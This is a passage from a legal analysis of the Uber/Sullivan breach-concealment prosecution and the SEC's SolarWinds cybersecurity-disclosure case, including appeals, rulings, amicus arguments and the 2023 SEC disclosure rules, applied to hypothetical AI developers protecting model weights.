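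Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach on 21 November 2017. The FTC had already reached a tentative settlement with Uber. The agency withdrew that settlement, added the 2016 breach to its complaint and required the company to report future breaches. It approved the tougher settlement in October 2018.

### The two crimes

Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan in August 2020. They later added three counts of wire fraud (fraud committed through electronic communications) but dropped them before trial. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement in 2022. The law firm Willkie (2022) reports that prosecutors gave weight to Uber's $148 million settlement with the states and to its cooperation, which included a promise to keep helping with the case against Sullivan.

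The first crime was obstruction of an agency proceeding, which carries up to five years in prison under section 1505 of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors had to prove that an agency had an open proceeding, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and "corruptly" tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. An open FTC investigation counts as a proceeding.

Section 1515(b) defines acting corruptly as acting with an improper purpose, such as by making a false or misleading statement or by withholding or concealing information. An attempt to obstruct does not have to succeed. The trial judge, William Orrick, also told the jury that obstruction did not need to be Sullivan's only or main aim, as long as it was a substantial one. That instruction weakens the defense that a security chief was mostly trying to protect customers or avoid bad publicity.

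The second crime, under section 4 of the code, is called misprision of a felony and carries up to three years in prison. A person commits it if they know that someone else has committed a federal felony, do not report it to the authorities and also take an active step to hide it. In Sullivan's case the felony was the hackers' break-in, and the active steps were the payment and the non-disclosure agreements.

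Misprision requires a felony but not an open investigation. In the earlier example, an AI developer had forty exemptions from its physical-key rule. If an executive hides the exemptions and no one has exploited them, there is no felony to conceal. If a hacker uses one of the exempt accounts to copy the weights, and the executive pays the hacker to sign a false statement about what happened, the executive is in much the same position as Sullivan.

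### A sentence of probation and a warning

The jury convicted Sullivan on both counts after a four-week trial. On 4 May 2023 Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison.

At the hearing, Judge Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why prosecutors had not charged him, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. The prosecutor declined to answer. Many security officers had written to Orrick in Sullivan's defence, but he doubted they understood the facts. Sullivan told the judge, "I should have fought for transparency."

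Orrick said he was giving Sullivan a break because the case was the first of its kind. If a similar case came before him the next day, he said, the defendant would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis". Sauer, Duva and Laing's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's reply to Sullivan's petition, quotes the remark from the sentencing transcript. Other judges are free to ignore the warning, and Orrick himself would have to consider the facts of the next case, but a security chief's lawyer could no longer argue that such a prosecution was unprecedented.

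The harm was also disputed. Orrick accepted that the data had never spread beyond the original hackers, and Sullivan's lawyers cite the judge's comment that the effort to contain the breach was "very successful". But the hackers later broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it too. Prosecutors blamed this partly on Sullivan's failure to report them.

### Three arguments on appeal

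Sullivan's main argument on appeal concerned the "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's inquiry. The idea comes from *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), in which the defendant had lied to an FBI agent who might or might not have testified before a grand jury. The Supreme Court held that the lie was too remote from the grand jury's proceeding to count as obstructing it. To be obstruction, the conduct must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding, and the defendant must know that it is likely to interfere.

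*Aguilar* concerned a related law on obstructing the courts. Sullivan argued that the same limit should apply to section 1505 and that the judge should have told the jury about it. Without that limit, his lawyers said, employees of any company under investigation could become criminals by doing their ordinary work. They cited a New York case about an investment banker who had told his staff to follow the bank's policy on deleting files. The appeals court threw out his conviction because the trial judge had explained the link to the jury incorrectly.

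In a letter of 31 May 2024, the government changed its position and agreed that section 1505 requires a link, but it insisted that the instructions as a whole had already conveyed this to Sullivan's jury.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction on 13 March 2025. Its 2006 precedent does not require a judge to give a separate instruction about the link between the defendant's conduct and the proceeding. Judge McKeown reasoned that the ordinary instructions implied this requirement, because the case involved a single proceeding that Sullivan undisputedly knew about, and the jury had to find that he intended to obstruct it. She added that a rational jury could have found a link under either definition the Supreme Court has used.

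Swaminathan and colleagues replied that intent differs from likely effect, since someone can intend to obstruct an inquiry by a method that will probably do nothing, as the defendant in *Aguilar* did. Their logic is right, but it is much harder to believe that the missing instruction changed the verdict. The FTC's lead lawyer did testify that the bug bounty programme "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation, but the FTC had asked in writing about breaches, and hiding a breach from an agency that has asked about them is very likely to impede its work.

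Sullivan also argued that the jury might have convicted him simply for not telling the FTC about the breach, although he personally had no legal duty to tell it. The court avoided deciding whether a conviction requires such a duty. Everyone agreed that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach, and another section of the code punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence. McKeown saw no realistic way for the jury to find that Sullivan had withheld the information to obstruct the FTC without also finding that he had caused Uber to break its duty.

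A security officer who keeps quiet at a company with no duty to speak might still escape a section 1505 charge. The FTC's broadly worded demand of May 2015 therefore mattered a great deal, because it required Uber to disclose specific information.

Sullivan's third argument, on misprision, was that Uber had retroactively authorized the hackers' access by bringing them into its bug bounty programme, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. At the least, he said, he had reasonably believed this. He had some support, because Clark had advised the team that it could treat the incident as a bug bounty if it secured the data and obtained a non-disclosure agreement.

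McKeown rejected the claim because the law on computer hacking requires permission at the moment of access. If permission could be changed afterwards, a company could withdraw it and turn an honest researcher's work from the day before into a crime, and hackers could steal data and demand retroactive permission along with the ransom. The court did not decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorize access in advance.

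McKeown noted, as evidence of what Sullivan believed, that an agreement truly meant to legalize the break-in would have described it accurately. Sullivan still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi a year later. He had also helped to bring a hacking case as a prosecutor, so he knew how seriously the law treated the offence.

The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion on 12 November 2025, again upholding the conviction, and refused to rehear the case with a larger panel. Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts were split, with two requiring a link under section 1505 and two rejecting it. The government replied that the Ninth Circuit had accepted the need for a link and had ruled only on the wording of one set of jury instructions. It added that trial judges might well give clearer instructions in future, now that the government had changed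 its position.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, so Sullivan's conviction stands. The Court's *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons, and a refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

### What he was convicted of, and what he was not

Sullivan's crimes were concealing information from an open federal inquiry and concealing a felony he knew about. The jury did not have to decide whether Uber's security was adequate or whether Uber had deceived its customers. If he had promptly reported the second breach to the FTC, Uber would have been embarrassed and might have faced a tougher settlement, but these charges would have had no basis.

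The case is therefore a weak precedent for prosecuting an executive over a false security page on a website, but a much stronger one for prosecuting an executive who learns that an answer to a regulator is wrong and lets the regulator keep relying on it. Sullivan did not have to write the answer about encryption himself to be liable. He supervised the first version, approved a later one and kept quiet about the evidence that it was wrong.

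### False statements when no inquiry is open

Section 1505 applies only if the agency has a proceeding under way. Section 1001 of the same code is broader and covers "any matter within the jurisdiction" of the federal government's executive, legislative or judicial branch. *18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to hide a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", to make a materially false or fraudulent statement, or to use a document known to contain such a statement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for obstruction. Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan under this section.

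The statement does not have to be under oath, and the agency need not have opened an investigation. A signed form that a company sends to a federal department in the ordinary course of business can be enough. A pre-training attestation could also be enough if a federal agency had authority over the subject. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted "knowingly and willfully", so an honest mistake is not a crime. A false statement is also not a crime if it could not matter to any government decision. To convict someone of hiding a fact, courts generally also require that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. Sullivan wanted the same requirement to apply under section 1505.

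Statements that are true but misleading are a harder problem. The Supreme Court dealt with one in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank, then another $20,000, then $89,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, took over collecting its loans. When Thompson received a bill for about $269,000 including interest, he phoned to dispute it and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that amount in the first loan, but his statement left out the other two.

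A jury convicted Thompson under section 1014, which prohibits a "false statement" made to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. The lower courts upheld the verdict because his words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in March 2025. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a misleading statement is not necessarily false, and that section 1014 prohibits only false ones. One example from the argument of a true but badly misleading statement was a doctor's claim to have performed an operation a hundred times, without mentioning that 99 of the patients died.

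The Court sent Thompson's case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find his statements false in context. Thompson conceded that context matters, and that the same reply would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000.

A defendant would rely on *Thompson*, even though it does not decide how to read section 1001, because that section's provision on statements also uses "false" and omits "misleading". Prosecutors could answer that section 1001 also prohibits "fraudulent" statements and hiding facts by a scheme, neither of which appears in the words Roberts was interpreting. Courts will have to decide how much that difference matters.

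Obstruction is broader on this point, and Roberts cited its definition in section 1515(b) as an example of a law that expressly covers misleading statements. Uber's answer about encryption, for example, referred only to "new" backup files, meaning those made since August 2014. If all the unencrypted data the hackers took had come from older files, the answer would have been literally true, and a charge of making a false statement might have failed. Sullivan could still have been guilty of obstruction for using the answer to mislead the FTC. When no inquiry is open, an agency's best protection against such answers is to ask a precise question, such as whether the company holds any unencrypted personal data.

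## The SolarWinds case and the 2024 ruling

The SEC's civil case against SolarWinds mostly concerned statements the company had chosen to publish, especially a page on its website. Joseph Sullivan's crimes at Uber, by contrast, depended on an open federal inquiry and a break-in he knew was a felony.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. It had never before alleged intentional fraud in a case about cybersecurity disclosure, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, nor had it treated weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. (The law firm had filed a brief supporting the defendants on behalf of former government officials.)

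On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the web page proceed. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, before trial.

Engelmayer was deciding a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume the SEC's factual allegations were true. No witness had testified, and SolarWinds had not yet presented its own evidence.

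### From Brown's first warnings to the Sunburst attack

SolarWinds, based in Austin, Texas, sells software for managing computer networks. Its main product, Orion, has deep access to customers' systems, so tampering with Orion can expose every organization that runs it.

Brown joined SolarWinds in July 2017 as vice president in charge of security and later became CISO. In internal presentations that August and September, he warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. Late in 2017, SolarWinds posted its Security Statement, which gave customers a standard answer to their questions about the company's defences.

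Some people at SolarWinds doubted that the page was accurate. The SEC alleged that one employee called it "aspirational". In January 2018 an engineering manager reported feedback that "we don't do some of the things that are indicated" in the page's section on software development.

SolarWinds sold shares to the public in October 2018, raising about $375 million. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), Brown repeated his warning about critical assets in another presentation that month.

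Also in 2018, a network engineer noticed people could connect to the company's network from devices it did not manage. He warned that an intruder who got in this way could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleged that hackers used this route from January 2019. They eventually hid malicious code, known as Sunburst, in Orion updates that as many as 18,000 customers installed in 2020. The hackers used Sunburst to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

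The US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, and the security company Palo Alto Networks both noticed suspicious activity involving Orion before anyone understood the cause. In December 2020 a third customer, the security company FireEye, found the malicious code and told SolarWinds, which disclosed the attack on 14 December. SolarWinds' share price fell by about 25% in two days.

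The SEC claimed that SolarWinds had misdescribed its security. The agency did not have to prove that weak passwords or loose access rules had let the hackers in, because the description would have been just as false if the attack had failed.

### Five claims and the evidence against them

The SEC challenged what the Security Statement said on five subjects. The right-hand column below lists the SEC's allegations, which no court has tested at trial.

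| Subject | What SolarWinds told customers | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | It gave people only the access they needed | SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need, and a presentation in March 2020 reported "significant deficiencies in user access management" |
| Passwords | It enforced complex passwords under a policy covering all applicable systems | The password to a server used for distributing software was "solarwinds123", and an outside researcher found it exposed online in 2019; employees also shared accounts |
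| Secure development | It tested security throughout the development of its software | The engineering manager's email of January 2018 conceded that the company needed to improve to meet expectations |
| Network monitoring | It monitored its systems for security threats | The network engineer warned in 2018 that an intruder could go undetected |
| NIST framework | It followed the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency | In a 2019 review, staff found that the company had 21 of 325 NIST security controls in place and had no programme or practice at all for 198 |

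The NIST figures are much weaker than some of the other evidence, because the 325 controls come from a separate, more demanding catalogue used for government systems. The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to organizing and assessing a security programme, and it has no pass mark. A company could honestly follow it and still find that its security was poor. An AI developer that claims to "follow" a published standard would have the same defence, unless the standard sets requirements that someone can check.

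The allegations about access were harder to explain away. SolarWinds had claimed to apply "least privilege", the principle that each person gets only the access their work requires. Giving administrator rights to employees who do not need them violates that principle.

Engelmayer found that the SEC had adequately alleged false statements about access controls and passwords. That was enough for the fraud claims over the page to go forward, so he did not need to decide whether the other three subjects could have supported a case on their own. He wrote that, on the facts the SEC alleged, SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cyber health".

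### Why a page for customers could deceive investors

The defendants argued that SolarWinds had written the Security Statement for customers. The timing supports this argument, because the company posted the statement nearly a year before it had any public shareholders.

Securities fraud law requires a deception "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. A false statement can qualify without addressing investors by name if the company publishes it where a reasonable investor might read it and rely on it. Anyone could read the Security Statement, and as Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* explains, the decisive point was that it stayed on the public website after the company sold shares. The claims could qualify even if SolarWinds did not repeat them in a securities filing.

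Engelmayer also thought the claims were plainly material. SolarWinds sold software to organizations that cared a great deal about security, so investors had reason to care whether its own security was sound. The materiality of a claim about model weights would depend on similar facts. Investors would probably care who could copy a company's model if it were expensive, unreleased and the company's main asset, but not if the company gave its weights away.

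The defendants also argued that the page was puffery. But SolarWinds had described particular practices, such as enforcing complex passwords, and a reader could compare them with what its staff did. Engelmayer did not require each sentence to contain a number or a technical measurement. "Least privilege" leaves some room for judgement about what access a job requires, but not enough to allow the widespread administrator rights that the SEC alleged.

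Another judge had let a fraud case over the Security Statement continue before Engelmayer did. Investors had sued SolarWinds in Austin, and in March 2022 Judge Robert Pitman, who later dismissed the CrowdStrike suit, allowed claims based on the statement to proceed. SolarWinds settled the investors' suit for $26 million.

### What Brown knew

The SEC had to allege scienter for its main fraud charges. The "strong inference" rule that Congress passed in 1995 applies only to private suits, but the SEC still had to describe the alleged fraud in detail and allege facts from which a court could infer Brown's state of mind.

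It did so mainly with documents containing warnings that Brown had written, presented or received from colleagues. The SEC also alleged that he was responsible for the Security Statement and shared it with customers. If all that was true, he let the company keep publishing the statement after seeing the evidence against it. These allegations were much stronger than a general claim that a security chief must know about security problems.

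Under the law that Engelmayer applied, the SEC could plead scienter by showing that a defendant had a motive and an opportunity for fraud, or by giving strong circumstantial evidence of conscious wrongdoing or recklessness. The second option did not require Brown to have gained personally from the deception. Brown's knowledge also counted against SolarWinds, because courts generally attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company when he acts for it.

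This reasoning gives security chiefs cause for worry. A conscientious one writes down weaknesses and asks for money to fix them, and those records can later help prove that he knew the company's public claims were false. Someone who never looked for weaknesses would leave less evidence, although deliberately avoiding the facts can itself be reckless. Brown's records put him at risk only because the published page contradicted them.

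### Scheme liability and people who did not write the statement

Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements applies to whoever "makes" them. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court defined the maker as the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement's content and whether to publish it. A security chief who supplies the facts for someone else's announcement may therefore not be its maker.

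The SEC also charged SolarWinds and Brown under the parts of the law that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, which can cover a person who knowingly spreads someone else's lie. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed prospective investors false statements that his boss had supplied. He was not the maker of the statements under *Janus*, but the Supreme Court held that he could be liable for a fraudulent scheme because he sent them intending to deceive.

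Courts in New York require more than a false statement for scheme liability, because otherwise every misstatement would also be a scheme. Spreading the statement can meet this requirement. Engelmayer let the scheme claims over the Security Statement proceed alongside the claims that it was false.

This second theory, scheme liability, could have mattered at a trial. Brown did not draft the Security Statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, so his lawyers could have disputed whether he made it. That would have been harder if he had the final say over its contents, but scheme liability gave the SEC an argument even if he did not. The SEC also accused him of aiding and abetting the company's fraud, a charge that requires knowingly or recklessly helping with someone else's violation.

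The same theory could reach an executive at an AI developer who never signs a pre-training attestation. Suppose a finance chief knows about the forty exemptions from the physical-key rule but sends investors the security officer's signed statement. The finance chief could be liable for a scheme, despite not having made the statement.

### Press releases, blogs and podcasts

The SEC also challenged remarks that SolarWinds and Brown had made in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. Brown had talked on a podcast about the company's "heavy-duty hygiene", and other remarks praised its commitment to high security standards. Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claims about these remarks because they were puffery.

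The same alleged weaknesses therefore produced opposite results for different statements. If SolarWinds was giving out administrator rights carelessly, "heavy-duty hygiene" was a poor description of its habits, but the phrase does not identify any particular habit, while the Security Statement did. Investors may hear a security chief's praise differently from an advertising slogan, since he is in a position to know, but the ruling gives little weight to that difference when the words are vague.

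### Warnings in the securities filings

SolarWinds had warned investors in its share offering and in later reports that cyberattacks could seriously damage its business. It named foreign states among the possible attackers and admitted that it might fail to anticipate or prevent an attack. The SEC called the warnings in the offering "generic and hypothetical" because they omitted the serious weaknesses that Brown and his colleagues had recorded.

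Engelmayer thought the warnings were enough. They described the danger in "stark and dire" terms, and the law did not require SolarWinds to list its individual weaknesses. He added that a more detailed warning could help attackers or mislead investors, who might assume that risks described in less detail were less serious.

His concern about attackers is reasonable, but the result doesn't help investors. A company with excellent security could have published the same warning, so investors couldn't use it to tell a careful company from a careless one. The important difference for a fraud claim is that the Security Statement, unlike the warnings, said that SolarWinds followed good practices, so the internal evidence directly contradicted it.

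The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings after the Trustee Program and Palo Alto Networks reported suspicious activity in 2020. Some employees had noticed similarities between the incidents. One of them messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied," after telling Palo Alto Networks that SolarWinds had not seen such activity before.

Engelmayer still rejected the argument. SolarWinds had investigated both incidents without finding the cause and did not yet know that hackers had tampered with Orion. It had also already warned investors that attacks were likely and could be severe. By contrast, when Alphabet reported no material change in its risks, Google's staff had already found the Google+ bug and understood what it exposed.

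By the same reasoning, an AI developer that notices strange traffic from the servers holding its weights might not have to update its warnings before it confirms a theft.

### The first reports of the attack

SolarWinds announced the Sunburst attack in an SEC filing on 14 December 2020, two days after learning of the malicious code. The company wrote that the code "could potentially allow" an attacker to compromise a customer's server and that it was still investigating whether anyone had successfully exploited it. The SEC alleged that this was misleading. It said that by then Brown had connected the code to the incidents at the Trustee Program and Palo Alto Networks, and that FireEye had reported a successful attack on its own systems.

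Engelmayer concluded that the SEC's claims about the disclosures after the attack "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation". The phrase "could potentially allow" looks too mild on its own for something that had already happened, but he read the filing as a whole. SolarWinds had disclosed that attackers had inserted the code into Orion, that as many as 18,000 customers might have installed it, and that there were reports of attacks using it. The company was at an early stage of its investigation.

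The fall in the share price supports Engelmayer's reading, since it suggests that the filing did not reassure investors. His approach has become more important because, since December 2023, the SEC has required public companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies will often have to describe an attack before they understand it. Engelmayer judged SolarWinds by its whole message and the information available at the time, but he did not allow companies to hide what they know.

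### Why poor security did not break the accounting rules

The SEC's most ambitious claim was that SolarWinds's weak cybersecurity violated a law on accounting controls, regardless of what the company had said about its security. Since 1977, federal law has required public companies to maintain "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, give reasonable assurance that people can access company assets only with management's authorization. The SEC reasoned that SolarWinds's source code, databases and products were assets, and that weak cybersecurity let people access them without authorization.

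The argument relies on the word "assets" but gives little weight to the word "accounting". Engelmayer held that Congress was concerned with the controls a company uses to record its transactions accurately and produce reliable financial reports. Congress had passed the law after companies used false records to hide bribes. Protecting something valuable does not make a password rule part of the accounting system.

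He also considered how far the SEC's reading would extend. It could let the SEC regulate how companies choose padlocks for storage sheds or check the backgrounds of night guards, since these measures also protect assets. It could even cover safety measures at a water park, because accidents would damage customer goodwill, which is one of the park's assets.

The ruling matters for model weights, which may be very valuable. Under the SEC's theory, a publicly traded AI developer that guarded its weights badly could have broken the law without making any claim about them. Engelmayer's ruling does not bind other judges, but it is a considerable obstacle to using the accounting rules this way. A cybersecurity weakness could still support an accounting case if it directly affected the accuracy of a company's financial records, for example by letting anyone log in to its accounting software and change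 them.

### Why two misjudged incidents were not enough

Another SEC rule requires public companies to have "disclosure controls", meaning procedures for getting important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. Under SolarWinds' plan, staff rated the severity of each security incident. They were supposed to rate any incident that affected several customers highly enough for senior executives to hear about it.

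SolarWinds staff rated the Trustee Program and Palo Alto Networks incidents below that level, but the SEC alleged that they should have recognized a problem affecting several customers. The SEC also complained that the engineer's 2018 warning about unmanaged devices had not reached the executives responsible for disclosure.

Engelmayer dismissed the claim because a company can make mistakes in using a reasonable procedure. The SEC had not alleged that the plan was badly designed or that staff frequently misrated incidents. Two errors, even with serious consequences, did not show that the system was deficient.

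The judge did not hold that a written plan is always enough. If staff routinely ignored the plan, or if it provided no way to report a major theft to senior executives, the SEC would have a stronger case. But this rule concerns how information moves inside a company. It would require a developer to have a workable way of considering whether to tell investors about a theft of model weights, but not to prevent the theft.

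### What the later evidence did to the SEC's story

After the ruling, the two sides exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. On 25 April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked Engelmayer for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about an important fact. The SEC now had to support its allegations with evidence.

The defendants argued mainly that the Security Statement had been true. They said that the SEC, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies". MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the passage, in which the defendants called the admission "a remarkable change of tune". *SolarWinds Seeks Final Win Over SEC's 'Face-Saving' Case* (Perera, 2025) reports that the company also accused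 the SEC of continuing the case to save face.

If the defendants described the SEC's admission fairly, it was a serious problem for the agency. The SEC's complaint said "This is not a case about isolated failures" and alleged pervasive weaknesses that SolarWinds had long known about. A company that routinely gives people only the access they need, but sometimes makes mistakes, has a good argument that "we follow least privilege" is true. But even the defendants' brief said that the SEC "all but concedes the point", which falls short of a full concession.

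The wording of a security claim determines how much an exception matters. A few employees with excessive access would not necessarily make a general description of the company's practice false, but a single exception disproves "every employee uses a physical key". An AI developer that makes an absolute claim like this tells its readers more, but runs a greater risk that the claim is false.

The SEC disputed that the problems were isolated. In June 2025 it asked for a trial, arguing that SolarWinds had hidden "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" from investors, according to *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit* (Corso, 2025).

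The two sides also disagreed about how to read the internal warnings. As quoted in MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025), the SEC objected to a defendant "disclaiming his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole'" and argued that a jury should decide whether to believe him. Brown was the only individual defendant.

Brown's explanation is plausible. A new security chief who wants a bigger budget has reason to make the current situation sound alarming, and "very vulnerable" is a judgement, much like the praise that courts dismiss as puffery. It is harder to dismiss an email about specific development practices that the company had advertised and was not following, or a password that an outsider found online. But the defendants could call these isolated mistakes, so a jury would have had to consider how often SolarWinds departed from each policy, as well as what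 Brown meant.

Even if the SEC had proved that the page was false, it would still have had to prove that the defendants were at fault. Morrison Foerster considered this "a particularly high hurdle", because Brown had not drafted the page and SolarWinds had published it for customers before it had public investors. The timing is a good argument that nobody wrote the page to sell shares, but it is less convincing for the period after October 2018, when SolarWinds left the page online while investors were buying its stock. Some of the charges required proof only of negligence, which would have made Brown's intentions less important.

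Engelmayer never ruled on these arguments. He had scheduled a hearing for 22 July 2025, but on 2 July the parties told him they had reached a settlement in principle and asked him to suspend the schedule, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025).

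## The dispute over punishing security officers, and the SEC's withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

Timothy Brown was the first CISO the SEC had charged over a company's cybersecurity statements, and many of his peers thought they could be charged too. In February 2024, more than 30 current and former security executives asked Judge Engelmayer to dismiss the case. By late March, after the SEC had revised its complaint, more than 50 people and organizations had signed an updated brief.

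Axios' *Chamber of Commerce, security executives file amicus briefs for SolarWinds* (2024) lists the others who supported SolarWinds. They included two groups that represent American businesses, the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, as well as the software lobby BSA and 21 former government officials, two of whom had served as national cyber director. Security officers and trade groups have an interest in less liability, but the officers also know better than most judges how a security team works.

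### The case against charging security officers

The SEC had used Brown's own written warnings as evidence of what he knew. In Cooley's *Motion of Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations for Leave* (2024), the officers argued that cybersecurity professionals "should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email." They predicted that others would write less, or skip voluntary self-assessments in case they found something. They also said that early assessments are often exaggerated or wrong but can look damning years later.

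They also pointed out that the SEC's complaint awkwardly cited Brown's presentations to senior executives as evidence against him while alleging that he had failed to make those executives understand how serious the risks were. A security officer who read the complaint might conclude that it was dangerous either way, whether or not they warned their bosses.

The officers also argued that the SEC's approach would help attackers. The SEC had faulted SolarWinds for leaving its specific weaknesses out of its securities filings. According to the officers, a company may have hundreds or thousands of unfixed weaknesses at any moment. Facebook had received more than 170,000 reports through its bug bounty programme since 2011, and software companies publicly reported almost 29,000 vulnerabilities in 2023 alone. Publishing a list of a company's unfixed weaknesses would give investors little useful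 information and help hackers a great deal. The SEC itself had said in 2018 that it did not expect companies to publish technical details that would make their systems easier to attack.

The officers thought early disclosure was especially risky during an attack, when a company's first beliefs may be wrong and a detailed announcement shows the intruders how much the company has discovered. They cited Justice Department advice to contain the damage first and to share details only with the government and other known victims. But in June 2023 the SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, had told companies to bring concerns about a breach to the SEC "sooner rather than later", even if they had not finished investigating, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Priorities Regarding Cybersecurity Enforcement*.

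The former officials were more worried about the government's access to information. Private companies run most computer systems in the United States, so the authorities often learn about an attack only if the victim tells them. Paul, Weiss (2024), the law firm that filed the officials' brief, said cases like this one might discourage companies from reporting attacks. A company that calls the FBI early also creates a dated record of what it knew.

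Finally, the officers thought the SEC was blaming the wrong person. CISOs often cannot choose the technology they protect and typically play no part in securities filings. The SEC had promised more restraint towards compliance officers, who check that a company follows the law. Six days before the agency sued Brown, Grewal told an audience of compliance officers that it does not "second-guess good faith judgments" made after reasonable inquiry, as Nicodemus (2023) reported. The security officers contrasted this policy with the SEC's treatment of Brown, who in their view faced liability essentially for doing his job.

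### The SEC's reply

Grewal, by contrast, said SolarWinds and Brown had engaged in "a campaign to paint a false picture of the company's cyber controls environment", as quoted in American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. According to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing*, the SEC's lawyers argued at a hearing in May 2024 that Brown had presented SolarWinds as a leader in security when he knew the opposite was true.

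This answers much of the chilling argument well. If the SEC's account was right, SolarWinds could have kept all of Brown's warnings and still avoided the fraud claims over its website by correcting the page. Finance staff also have to write down the problems they find, and that does not entitle a company to publish accounts it knows are false. The officers' best response was that finance executives have detailed rules and guidance under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, while Congress has never passed a comparable law for CISOs.

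Their point about securities filings may be true of most CISOs, but it was a weaker defence for Brown. The SEC identified him as the "owner" or "approver" of the Security Statement. It also alleged that the executives responsible for the filings relied on "subcertifications" he had signed, which were internal statements confirming that he had told them about every known weakness.

A subcertification is very close to a security attestation, except that it is written for people inside the company. A finance chief at an AI developer might well ask for one before telling investors that the model weights are safe. If the security officer signs it knowing about the forty exemptions from the physical-key rule, the company could mislead its investors even though the finance chief believes the statement is true.

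In July 2024, Engelmayer dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' risk warnings and its first reports of the attack, which greatly weakened the argument about helping hackers. But he let the claims about the web page proceed, with Brown's own warnings as part of the evidence, so security officers still had reason to worry about internal records.

The remaining risk is greatest for security officers who have recorded a problem but cannot change a public claim that contradicts it. They are probably safer if they ask in writing for a correction than if they say nothing.

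### Did security officers stop writing things down?

The briefs' supporters offered little evidence that a chilling effect had occurred. The security officers wrote that the SEC's action had "probably" already chilled discussion in some cases, but gave no example. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told reporters in February 2024 that companies were already holding back voluntary disclosures, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC's SolarWinds Action Already Having Chilling Effect on Voluntary Cyber Disclosures* (2024). Carlin may have seen this in his practice, but he had also signed the former officials' brief and helped lead the cybersecurity practice of the firm that filed it. The lawsuit was also only three months old when he spoke.

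The officers did have figures on staffing. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated in 2023 that the United States was short of 482,985 cybersecurity workers. A witness told Congress that employers had only 69 skilled workers for every 100 they wanted. But he also said that annual demand had grown by 200 percent in ten years, so the shortage had causes much older than the SEC's lawsuit. In February 2023, eight months before the SEC sued, the research firm Gartner predicted that nearly half of cybersecurity leaders would change jobs by 2025. None of these figures measures how many people the lawsuit drove away.

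A better test would compare internal risk reports from before and after October 2023, at companies more and less exposed to SEC enforcement. Companies keep these reports confidential, and even a researcher with access would struggle to separate the effect of the SolarWinds case from that of Joseph Sullivan's conviction a year earlier. Public disclosures are easier to count, but the SEC changed the rules on them at almost the same time, which makes them harder to interpret.

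### The 2023 disclosure rules

The SEC adopted those rules in July 2023. A company must report an incident within four business days of judging it material, and must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Each year, companies must also describe how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work.

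The SEC had proposed asking companies whether they had a chief information security officer and whom that person reported to. It dropped the idea because it did not want to pressure companies into a particular structure. The final rules require companies to describe their security arrangements but set no minimum standard for them.

If thieves copied a publicly traded AI developer's most valuable weights, the developer would probably have to report the theft under these rules once it had discovered it and judged it material. It would not have to report the forty exemptions as an incident if nobody had exploited them. A company cannot stay completely silent about security, because it must include the annual description, and any specific claim it makes there can later prove false.

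The rules outlasted the SolarWinds case. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, treated them as in force at the end of 2025 and warned that private litigants and other regulators could use the required statements against companies.

### Four settlements in October 2024

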